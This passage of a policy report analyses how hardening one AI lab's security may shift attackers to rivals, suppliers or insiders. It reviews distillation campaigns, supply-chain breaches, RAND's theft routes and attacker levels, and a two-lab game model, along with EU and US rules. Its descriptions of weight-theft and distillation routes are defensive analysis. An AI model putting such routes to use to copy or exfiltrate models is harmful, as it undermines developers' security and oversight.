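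For some purposes, attackers already have little reason to steal a model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that have earned Anthropic most of its money. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. State hackers can run a model like this on their own computers, without the restrictions that Anthropic or OpenAI would impose.

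This makes theft less tempting and also limits what security can achieve. A state would still have two strong reasons to steal a model. It may need the newest abilities during a crisis, when four months is a long time, or it may want to build on the stolen model and overtake its maker.

### Copying a model through its public service

Others can also copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which a company can collect by paying for the public service. Developers often use it legitimately with their own models.

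NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) alleges that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, collected billions of tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models for distillation, against the developers' terms and likely with the Chinese government's awareness. Anthropic had already alleged in February that three Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query Claude millions of times. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic later named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the labs it accuses.

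Both sets of allegations come from the American side, and some details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied a list of models, including GPT-5, to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 months after DeepSeek released R1, so GPT-5 cannot have contributed to the original R1. The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, but outsiders would find it hard to check how much of the companies' progress came from copying.

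If the account is broadly right, it undermines the idea that attackers must choose between developers. The companies copied four American developers at the same time. They also prepared for resistance by sending requests through several cloud providers and resellers. When one route was blocked, their software automatically switched to another, which is a form of tactical displacement.

The alleged campaigns to copy models from their answers are not good evidence that weight security pushed anybody towards copying. They began in 2024 at the latest, when some labs were easy to steal from, according to Gladstone AI. Paying for answers was probably just cheaper and safer than stealing weights. The alleged copiers were also companies improving their products, not spies.

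The influence could run the other way in future. According to the agencies, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, one of the open models that have nearly caught up, partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If American developers stop the copying, open-weight models may fall further behind, and stolen weights would be worth more. A lab that stops copiers from using its public service should therefore expect more interest in its weights.

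### Warnings that protect other labs

Hardening one lab can also make the others safer. A lab with good monitoring is more likely to catch an intruder and identify the tools and addresses he uses, which other labs can then block. APT10 stopped using its main malicious program after FireEye described it publicly. Anthropic says it shares intelligence about attacks with the authorities and, where appropriate, with industry partners. The American agencies want developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see so that they can spot campaigns spread across several companies.

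In the two-developer example, a warning that cut the second lab's risk from 40 to 30 per cent would lower the chance of at least one theft to 37 per cent, nine points below what the first lab achieves alone. The second lab would get this benefit without matching the first lab's spending. The size of the benefit is a guess, because public evidence that sharing warnings has prevented a theft of weights is lacking, and the warnings may be about lesser attacks.

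Sharing security information also conflicts with secrecy. Anthropic told Reuters that it limits what it publishes about its security because details help attackers, but the same details would help a smaller developer protect itself. Private warnings avoid most of this conflict, because a rival's security team can learn what to block without the attacker finding out what the first lab noticed.

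## Suppliers, cloud partners and insiders as other ways into the same lab

An attacker that cannot get into a lab directly may still want that lab's model more than a rival's, and can go through a company that works for the lab or a member of its staff. This is tactical displacement, because the target stays the same and only the route changes. If an employee steals the model in place of an outside hacker, it is also perpetrator displacement. The hardened lab keeps its model if the attacker turns to a rival, but loses it to a theft from its cloud host.

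### What other companies hold

No lab builds and runs its models entirely by itself. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by a British innovation company and an Oxford University research centre, traces the chain from chips and rented computers through data and models to the services that customers use. Outside firms have something a thief might want at nearly every stage:

- Cloud hosts own the machines that store and run the weights, so they are the outsiders most likely to have a complete copy.
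- Data-centre operators control the buildings, and with them physical access to the machines.
- Makers of chips and servers handle the equipment before the lab does, and write the basic software built into it.
- Software suppliers write code that runs inside the lab's systems, close to its passwords and keys. Many of them are volunteers who maintain free libraries.
- Data contractors produce training material, so they know something about what a lab is teaching its next model.
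- Evaluators can use a model to test it, sometimes before its release, but usually have no copy of the weights.

Encrypting weights in storage does not fully protect them from a cloud host, because the processor normally needs them in readable form to run the model. One remedy is confidential computing, which decrypts data only inside a sealed part of the processor that the machine's owner cannot read. RAND (2024), which introduced the five-level security scale, included this among its urgent recommendations but considered it harder to carry out than the others.

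Some customers run a model on their own premises, which creates another copy that someone outside the lab must guard. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, of the best models of their time whose weights had leaked permanently. Plexal and GCSCC list one such leak, of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, among supply chain incidents. Meta had been giving LLaMA to outside researchers, so nobody had to break into Meta to get it.

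Organisations often know little about their own suppliers. In a survey for the Plexal and GCSCC paper, 14 of the 18 respondents (78 per cent) said they had only a limited or partial view of their AI supply chain. The sample was small, and respondents came from fields such as finance, transport and defence, so the result is better evidence about companies that buy AI than about the labs that make it.

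### RAND's routes and attackers

RAND based its 2024 study on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. It sorted the ways of stealing weights into nine classes. Four of them concern the lab's own computer systems:

- running unauthorised code on them
- using stolen passwords or other credentials
- defeating the system that controls access
- going around that system, for example by finding a less secure copy of the data.

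The other five are attacks specific to AI (such as distillation), unusual access to networks (such as wiretaps), physical entry, supply chain attacks and human intelligence. Supply chain attacks can target a lab's equipment, the outside code it uses or vendors that have its information. Human intelligence means working through people, for instance by bribing or extorting them or by getting a spy hired.

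RAND warns that strong security against one class of attack does not protect a lab from the others. A lab that hardens only its logins leaves most of the classes open, so attackers can switch to another method, a shift known as tactical displacement.

The study also ranked attackers by the resources they can put into a single operation. RAND reproduced the ranking in its 2026 report on protecting research methods. The table gives approximate upper limits.

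| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state groups on ordinary operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

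Insiders share level 3 with crime syndicates, although most have far less money and skill. Their existing access makes up for this, and RAND judged that robust defence against either group takes a similar investment. Each level also includes the abilities of those below it, so a state can pay an employee and combine that person's access with the skills of its own hackers.

According to RAND, the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 level 4 operations a year. If one of them devoted a tenth of these to AI, it could run nearly one a year against each of the 11 developers whose weight-security policies METR counted. Each operation could use both hackers and recruiters, because the level 4 team RAND describes includes both.

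For a report published in July 2026, RAND asked twenty experts about the theft of research methods. They rated attacks through software suppliers as highly feasible for attackers at all levels, even amateurs, because so much AI development depends on free code that anyone can contribute to or imitate. They rated hardware tampering as much harder for attackers at the two lowest levels. They considered human intelligence operations the most serious threat.

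That judgement only partly applies to weights, because nobody can memorise several terabytes of numbers. To steal weights, a recruited employee has to copy them or help somebody else copy them, and both leave traces that a lab can look for.

Governments have published less on these routes. Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research supported the Plexal and GCSCC paper, but the paper does not represent the government's views. The American agencies' advisory of September 2026 covered the copying of models through their public services. The labs have made their most specific statements about suppliers after something went wrong.

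### What a lab can close by itself

A lab can update its own software, require strong logins and delete stray copies of its weights, but it has much less control over a supplier's security. At level 2 of RAND's scale, a lab reviews the security of its vendors, and at level 3 its supply chain should be about as secure as the lab itself. The lab can write this requirement into a contract or change supplier, but it cannot watch the supplier's network every day.

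Defences around the weights are more useful against displacement than defences at the entrance, because an attacker who changes route to avoid the login still meets them. A stronger login stops an intruder with a stolen password but not one who gets in through a compromised software update. Limiting how fast data can leave the system affects both, as does requiring a second employee to approve access or giving staff an interface that lets them use the weights without being able to copy them. Anthropic's published controls include the data limit and the second approval.

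A lab's own defences protect only the copies of its model weights that it holds itself. If a cloud host or customer has another copy, the lab depends on that company's controls. This is why RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems. A cloud host may still guard its copy better than the lab could, since RAND also notes that organisations gain a good deal of protection by using modern cloud providers.

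A copy's security also depends on the country that hosts it. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state stealing in secret, but says that labs will find protection much harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil. The same would presumably apply to a data centre that a lab rents in such a country, however secure the lab's headquarters are.

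In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable states, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. At that time, no lab could have closed every route against such states, even if its suppliers had done everything it asked.

### Breaches at the labs' suppliers

Between November 2025 and May 2026, companies and news outlets reported at least five security incidents in which attackers reached an AI lab or its assets through a third party.

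| Way in | What the intruders got | Weights | Held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Names, email addresses, rough locations and account identifiers of OpenAI users | None | Nobody named |
| LiteLLM and Mercor, March 2026 | Up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, by the hackers' own account | None reported | Criminal groups TeamPCP and Lapsus$ |
| Axios library, March 2026 | Probably nothing from OpenAI | None reported | A North Korea-linked group seeking money |
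| Evaluation contractor, April 2026 | Use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | None reported | Members of a private chat group |
| TanStack library, May 2026 | Some credentials from OpenAI's code stores | None reported | Nobody named |

Mixpanel supplied web analytics for the site where OpenAI's business customers manage their accounts. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) stresses that the intruder did not enter OpenAI's own systems and took no passwords, payment details or conversations. The stolen email addresses were mainly useful for sending convincing fake emails. Mixpanel noticed the intruder on 9 November, but OpenAI could not see exactly what it had lost until Mixpanel gave it the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel and raised its security requirements for all its suppliers.

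Mercor was closer to the labs' secrets, because it recruits experts in subjects such as medicine and law to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, describes how the group TeamPCP hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that connects software to AI services. The code collected credentials from whoever installed it, and was found and removed within hours. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

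Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have Mercor's source code and database records, and published samples that appeared to include internal messages. It is unclear how the gang got them, though security researchers think TeamPCP had begun working with such gangs. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations.

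The four-terabyte figure comes from the gang. If it is right, criminals took about as much data from a supplier as the weights of a frontier model take up. The size of the weights is a real obstacle to a thief only where someone limits or monitors outgoing data.

Users download the other free library, Axios (unrelated to the news outlet), more than 100 million times a week. On 31 March 2026 an attacker put malicious code into two versions of it, which were available for about three hours, and an automated process that OpenAI uses to certify its Mac apps ran one of them. OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the intruders probably did not get the certificate, which would have let them pass off their own software as OpenAI's, but it replaced the certificate anyway.

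Google's threat analysts Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) attribute the Axios attack to UNC1069, a group they describe as financially motivated and linked to North Korea. The attack is the only one of the five incidents with a reported link to a state. Nothing in their description suggests that the group was after AI models, and OpenAI was one of a very large number of users of the library.

After that attack, OpenAI began to install new protections, including a setting that blocks packages published too recently for anyone to have checked them. When malicious code got into TanStack, another free library, in May, two employees' computers still lacked the new settings. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the settings would have stopped the download. The intruders took some credentials from the code repositories those two employees could reach. OpenAI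 found no evidence that the intruders had used the credentials or taken any intellectual property.

The attack probably did not shift to these two computers from the ones OpenAI had protected. Malicious code in a library reaches every computer that downloads it. As with fully automated fraud, the two would therefore have been just as exposed if OpenAI had protected none of the others.

The Mythos incident involved a person with legitimate access. Anthropic announced a limited test of its Mythos model on 7 April and, according to The Next Web (2026), withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a private Discord chat were using it the same day. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they got in partly through the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Bloomberg's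 source said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for hacking.

Anthropic said it had no sign that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. The lab can cut off users who enter this way because they depend on its service, but it cannot take back stolen weights. Still, the group had access to the model for about two weeks before the story came out. A state with the same login could have used that time to look for flaws in other people's software without stealing the weights.

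None of these accounts describes a state trying to steal a model through a supplier. That is weak evidence that states do not try, because spies conceal their thefts, while extortion gangs advertise theirs to get paid. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of never become public. The five incidents are better evidence that the routes work. Intruders got into two of OpenAI's internal systems through software suppliers within seven weeks.

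### Recruiting somebody inside

The port of Rotterdam is the clearest example of insiders taking over from outsiders. After the port introduced measures to make crime harder, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking. CREST reports that they worked for port companies or government agencies, and helped organised criminals by getting round security checks or supplying information and access cards.

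The security probably made the employees worth recruiting. A smuggler has no use for an access card if he can walk in without one, and the stricter the checks, the more he will pay somebody who can avoid them.

However, Rotterdam is the only case of perpetrator displacement that CREST's review found. Insiders are also unusually useful to drug smugglers. A trafficker needs an employee's help for a few minutes with one container, and can ask the same employee to help with the next. Many port employees could provide that help.

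The insider cases at AI companies look different. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The stolen documents described how to build and run the systems but did not include model weights. Ding already had access through his job, and the case was not about hackers who had failed to get in. The contractor in the Mythos case apparently shared access with an online group, and nobody has reported that a foreign intelligence service recruited him.

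Neither case, then, is an example of displacement. They show that insiders can do harm at AI companies whether or not security has blocked anyone else. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk but differed widely on how feasible bribery, extortion and planted employees were. RAND's security levels include protection against insiders only from level 3. If the assessments reported by the Financial Times are right that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below that level, the two companies may still lack some of this protection.

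A lab can make recruitment harder by letting fewer people reach the weights. Suppose that one employee in 500 would accept a bribe. If 1,000 people have access, the chance that at least one would accept is 86 per cent. If 50 have access, it is less than 10 per cent. If the lab also requires a second person's approval, the chance that a briber could find two willing people among the 50 is about half a per cent. The briber might deceive the second person instead of paying them, so the real benefit would be smaller. Still, limiting access can make both recruitment and hacking harder, whereas a better fence at a port does not make recruitment harder.

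It is harder to avoid hiring a spy in the first place, because he will have prepared for the background checks. RAND's 2026 report relies mainly on dividing research into compartments, so that a planted employee learns only one part of it. The report acknowledges that such people remain difficult to detect.

### Cheaper, or already preferred?

An attack through a shared software library costs little per victim. TeamPCP did its work once and affected thousands of companies. If such an operation cost $1 million, the limit for RAND's level 3, and reached 1,000 companies, it would cost $1,000 per company. A direct attack on a well-defended lab is unlikely to cost so little. A library attack may cost a state even less, because the state already has the tools and staff, and RAND points out that states care about the extra cost of one more operation.

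A lab's weights can be hard to steal even when the lab is easy to enter. Attackers who got into OpenAI through the two libraries would still have had to find the weights, get permission to read them and copy terabytes unnoticed. Attackers could use Mercor to get training data and information about projects, which a state might want for its own models. Of the outsiders listed above, only a cloud host, a data centre or a customer that runs the model itself is likely to have the whole set of weights, and none of the five incidents involved one of these.

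The timing also suggests that attackers already preferred shared software. The people who poisoned LiteLLM, Axios and TanStack would have reached thousands of companies however well any lab had protected its logins. Like the Cloud Hopper hackers, they seem to have chosen suppliers because suppliers gave them access to many companies. OpenAI says that attackers increasingly target shared software and development tools rather than individual companies. RAND's experts rated each type of attack against an average technology company with only basic security, so their high scores for attacks through software suppliers reflect a route that was open before any hardening.

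The effect of hardening on the use of insiders is harder to judge. Experience in Rotterdam suggests that better security increases the demand for them, and the same reasoning about access cards applies to a lab. But a state that runs both hackers and agents has no reason to wait for the hackers to fail before using its agents. Hardening would most likely lead such a state to put more effort into insiders it was already trying to use.

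How much this harms the lab depends on whether the state uses one route or several. Suppose the state has a 30 per cent chance of getting the weights in a year by attacking the lab's own systems, a 15 per cent chance through a supplier and a 10 per cent chance through an employee. The lab then improves its systems and cuts the chance of a successful direct attack to 5 per cent.

| What the state does | Chance of theft before | Chance of theft after |
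|---|---|---|
| Uses only the best route | 30% | 15% |
| Uses all three, with no change of effort | 46% | 27% |
| Uses all three, then doubles its chance through the supplier | 46% | 40% |

A state that can use only one route moves to the supplier when the lab improves its own defences, but the risk still halves because the supplier was the worse option. The risk falls whenever a blocked attacker turns to a route it had rejected as less likely to succeed, as long as its chance there has not improved. If the supplier had been the best route from the start, with a 35 per cent chance of success, say, the state would already have been using it, and better defences on the lab's own systems would not have reduced the risk.

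If a state uses all three routes, the lab faces a larger risk that it can't remove alone. Even perfect protection against direct attacks would leave a 23.5 per cent chance of theft through the supplier or the employee. If the state also moves its idle hackers to the supplier and doubles its chance of success there, the lab loses most of its gain.

These figures treat the routes as separate, but an intruder who enters through a supplier's software still has to get the weights out of the lab. If the improvement includes a strict limit on outgoing data, it lowers the supplier and employee figures as well as the direct one. Suppose it halves both, to 7.5 and 5 per cent. The total chance of theft then falls to 17 per cent, or to 23 per cent if the state again doubles its chance of success through the supplier. Under the same pressure, a lab that had only strengthened its logins would face a 40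 per cent chance of theft.

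## Hardening one target or all of them

A lab that hardens its own systems also changes the risk that its rivals face. Economists call this side effect an externality because the lab neither pays for the harm nor earns anything from the benefit. The effect tends to be harmful when attackers can see the protection, as with guards at Italian banks, and helpful when they cannot, as with LoJack trackers.

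Maheshri and Mastrobuoni argue that taxing visible guards can be a mistake, because a guard who sends robbers to the next branch also gives that branch a stronger reason to hire one. The textbook response would be to tax visible guards because they harm others, and to subsidise hidden trackers because they help others.

### Why "nobody" and "everybody" can both last

In their model, a bank compares the yearly cost of a guard, c, with what the guard would save it. L is the bank's loss from a robbery, and p is the yearly chance of one, which depends on whether the bank has a guard (1 or 0) and on how many neighbours have one (n). The bank hires a guard if:

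p(0, n) − p(1, n) > c ÷ L

The left side, which the paper calls the guard premium, is the reduction in risk that the bank gets from its own guard. The model assumes that guards reduce robberies at their own branch but push some of them to neighbours, and that unguarded neighbours receive more of these than guarded ones. The premium therefore grows as neighbours hire guards, and it is largest for the last bank on a street without one, which attracts the robbers that all the others turn away.

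Similar banks can settle into having no guards or having a guard at every bank. When no bank has a guard, the premium may be too small to cover the cost, so none hires first. When every bank has one, a bank that dismissed its guard would become the easy target, so none does. Banks that differ can also settle with guards at only some of them. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni give an example with four banks in which either two or all four hire guards, but never three, because the third bank would want a guard only if the fourth had one too. If three guards were best for society, this market would always have too few or too many.

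In the paper's preferred estimates, a guard lowers a bank's yearly risk of robbery by 3.4 percentage points if no neighbour has a guard and by 5.9 points if all of them do. If a guard costs €40,000 a year, no bank would hire first when a robbery costs it less than about €1.2 million, and none would dismiss its guard when a robbery costs more than about €680,000. (The paper gives slightly different thresholds, €1.37 million and €662,000.) Between these amounts, banks could remain either all guarded or all unguarded. But the 2.5-point difference between the two reductions in risk has a standard error of 1.5 points, so it could be due to chance. If there were no difference, the two thresholds would be the same and this range would disappear.

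Actual hiring fits the model loosely. Among neighbouring pairs of branches with at least one guard in 2000, over 40 per cent had two, about twice the share expected by chance according to the paper. But neighbouring branches face the same robbers, so both might hire guards without responding to each other.

Maheshri and Mastrobuoni prefer rules that apply to every bank in a market to taxes or subsidies. A tax changes the cost of a guard, but it may still leave two stable outcomes, one where all banks hire guards and one where none do. A requirement or a ban moves every bank to the same outcome. But getting every bank to hire guards is not always worthwhile. In their simulations, an extra guard saves €1,000 or less a year in stolen cash, a small fraction of his salary, although this leaves out the value of safety to staff and customers. They would consider encouraging guards in big cities,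 where there are many targets, and discouraging them in the countryside.

### Two labs deciding whether to harden

The model applies to labs if attackers move between them. In an invented example, two labs each face a 30 per cent chance of having their model weights stolen in a year if neither hardens. If only one hardens, its own risk falls to 10 per cent and the other's rises to 45 per cent. If both harden, each faces 15 per cent. L is now a lab's own loss from a theft. Hardening costs a quarter of L, and each theft costs society 3L, including the lab's loss.

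| | First lab's risk | Second lab's risk | Cost to first lab | Cost to second lab | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hardens | 30% | 30% | 0.30L | 0.30L | 1.8L |
| Only the first hardens | 10% | 45% | 0.35L | 0.45L | 1.9L |
| Both harden | 15% | 15% | 0.40L | 0.40L | 1.4L |

A lab that hardens alone spends 0.25L to avoid an expected loss of 0.20L, so neither lab hardens first. Once one has hardened, the other can avoid an expected loss of 0.30L for the same 0.25L, so it hardens too. The outcome is worst for society when only one lab hardens, because three quarters of the risk that lab avoids shifts to its rival, and the hardening itself costs money.

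The labs are better off if neither hardens, at 0.30L each, than if both do, at 0.40L each, so they would not voluntarily agree to harden together. A lab that expects its rival to follow has even less reason to go first. Hardening both is worthwhile only because thefts also hurt other people. If a theft did society less than about 1.7L of harm, it would be better for neither lab to harden.

A rule that made both labs harden would be fairly easy to enforce in this example, because a lab that stopped while its rival continued would raise its own cost from 0.40L to 0.45L. A government could also pay one lab to harden first. A little over 0.05L would be enough if that lab expected its rival to do nothing, and the rival would then harden at its own expense.

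The example assumes more displacement than the best estimates for cars and banks. If only a third of the risk moved and the other figures stayed the same, the second lab's risk would rise to about 37 per cent. Society's cost with one hardened lab would be 1.65L, which is lower than with none. But the second lab would save only 0.22L by following, so it would not harden. Less displacement makes it more useful for one lab to harden alone, and gives its rival less reason to follow. Hardening both would still be best for society, but a rule would have to make both labs do it against their own interest.

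### The EU code

The closest thing to a common security standard for AI developers is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed this chapter. Meta declined, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The Commission's list of signatories doesn't include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Alibaba. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way, according to the European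 Commission's *General FAQ*.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lets each company choose which attackers it will defend against, but they must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders and "other expected threat actors". The list does not name state attackers, so a company has to prepare for them only if it expects them.

The code is more specific about protective measures, which include a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encryption, limits on how fast data can leave the systems that use the weights, and tests by people acting as attackers. Companies must protect their Wi-Fi as well as their wired network and keep guest networks separate, two precautions aimed at the weaknesses that Russian hackers used against the American organisation with the Ukraine experts. A company may replace a listed measure with another that serves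 the same purpose, but must justify the change to the EU's AI Office.

The code exempts any model less capable than one that anybody can download, since the weaker model is hardly worth stealing. The exemption may be hard to apply to a model that is weaker overall but better at hacking.

The duties apply to the companies that sign, so a cloud host or the author of a free software library has no duties merely because a lab depends on it. Some measures affect suppliers indirectly. The register must include copies of unreleased weights in every location, which would cover a rented data centre, and companies must check the background of contractors who could get access to the weights. The code also calls for confidential computing "as appropriate", which would help keep a cloud host from reading the weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent out computers, but they signed as model providers.

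CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard that may influence what people expect of developers elsewhere. The chapter sets a minimum for ordinary precautions, but two companies could both comply while preparing for very different attackers.

### The American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the laws apply to any company whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold only a handful of models have passed. California and Illinois place the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

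These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that in Illinois the framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer. An earlier version of the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, specified transfer by "internal or external parties", which would include a dishonest employee or a supplier. In California, the framework must describe cybersecurity practices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the core requirements substantially the same in all three states.

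A developer can meet these requirements by describing its security, however weak it is. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that from January 2028 Illinois will also require large developers to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the framework requirements. A lab that follows its own framework closely could still pass the audit even if it could not stop a state attacker.

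The rules on reporting incidents also leave a gap. According to *Big tech, meet big oversight*, McDonald Hopkins' summary of the Illinois law, the theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it leads to death or injury. A spy agency that quietly copied a model would probably cause neither for some time, so the law would do little to warn other labs.

Coverage is incomplete in two ways. A cloud host or data contractor that trains no frontier model is not a frontier developer, so the duties do not apply to it. A young company with a powerful model and revenue below $500 million has only the lighter duties, and could become the easy target, as old cars without immobilisers did in the Netherlands. Crowell & Moring cites a projection that about 30 models will pass the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and some of these may well belong to companies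 with revenue below $500 million.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies also take account of what rivals do. Google says in its policy that some protections help only if others match them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

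Anthropic went further in February 2026, replacing a policy that had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the old policy presented some of these industry-wide recommendations as commitments Anthropic would meet alone.

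Anthropic mostly treats protection against states as a matter for the whole industry. It promises to keep at least its current protections, which it calls ASL-3. For models that could take over most AI research or help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, it recommends that developers reach roughly level 4 on RAND's security scale. It does not promise to reach that level by itself, though it commits to ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers. The recommended level also depends on the attackers, because those that had joined a credible industry-wide safety agreement would no longer count as threats to one another's model weights.

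An appendix lists three promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern models that can automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development where necessary until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can.
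- If any competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic bases its case for conditions on the same collective-action problem that Google DeepMind described. It argues that if careful companies stopped to improve their safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The two-lab example gives this some support, since society does slightly worse when only one lab hardens than when neither does. A promise to match a rival also reassures the rival that it will not fall behind by spending on security.

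But if each lab promises only to match the others, they can all keep their promises while nobody hardens. In the example, a promise to follow adds nothing, because the second lab already has a reason to harden once the first has done so. The labs need one of them to go first. Anthropic's promise to act while it leads requires it to go first for as long as the lead lasts. Its promise to match applies only when every relevant competitor has strong protection, so a single competitor with weak protection releases Anthropic from it.

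The argument for waiting also seems weaker for securing weights than for pausing development, because a company that hardens alone still protects its own model, whereas one that pauses alone falls behind its rivals. In the two-lab example, hardening alone reduces the cost to society unless more than about 58 per cent of the risk moves to the other lab. The best estimates of displacement for cars and banks are below that, though the one for banks is close.

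Labs would also struggle to tell when a condition had been met. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which of its scenarios applies. The published frameworks and the Illinois audits should give labs some evidence about each other. Developers have to publish a copy of each audit report, but they may redact the details a rival would most need to see.
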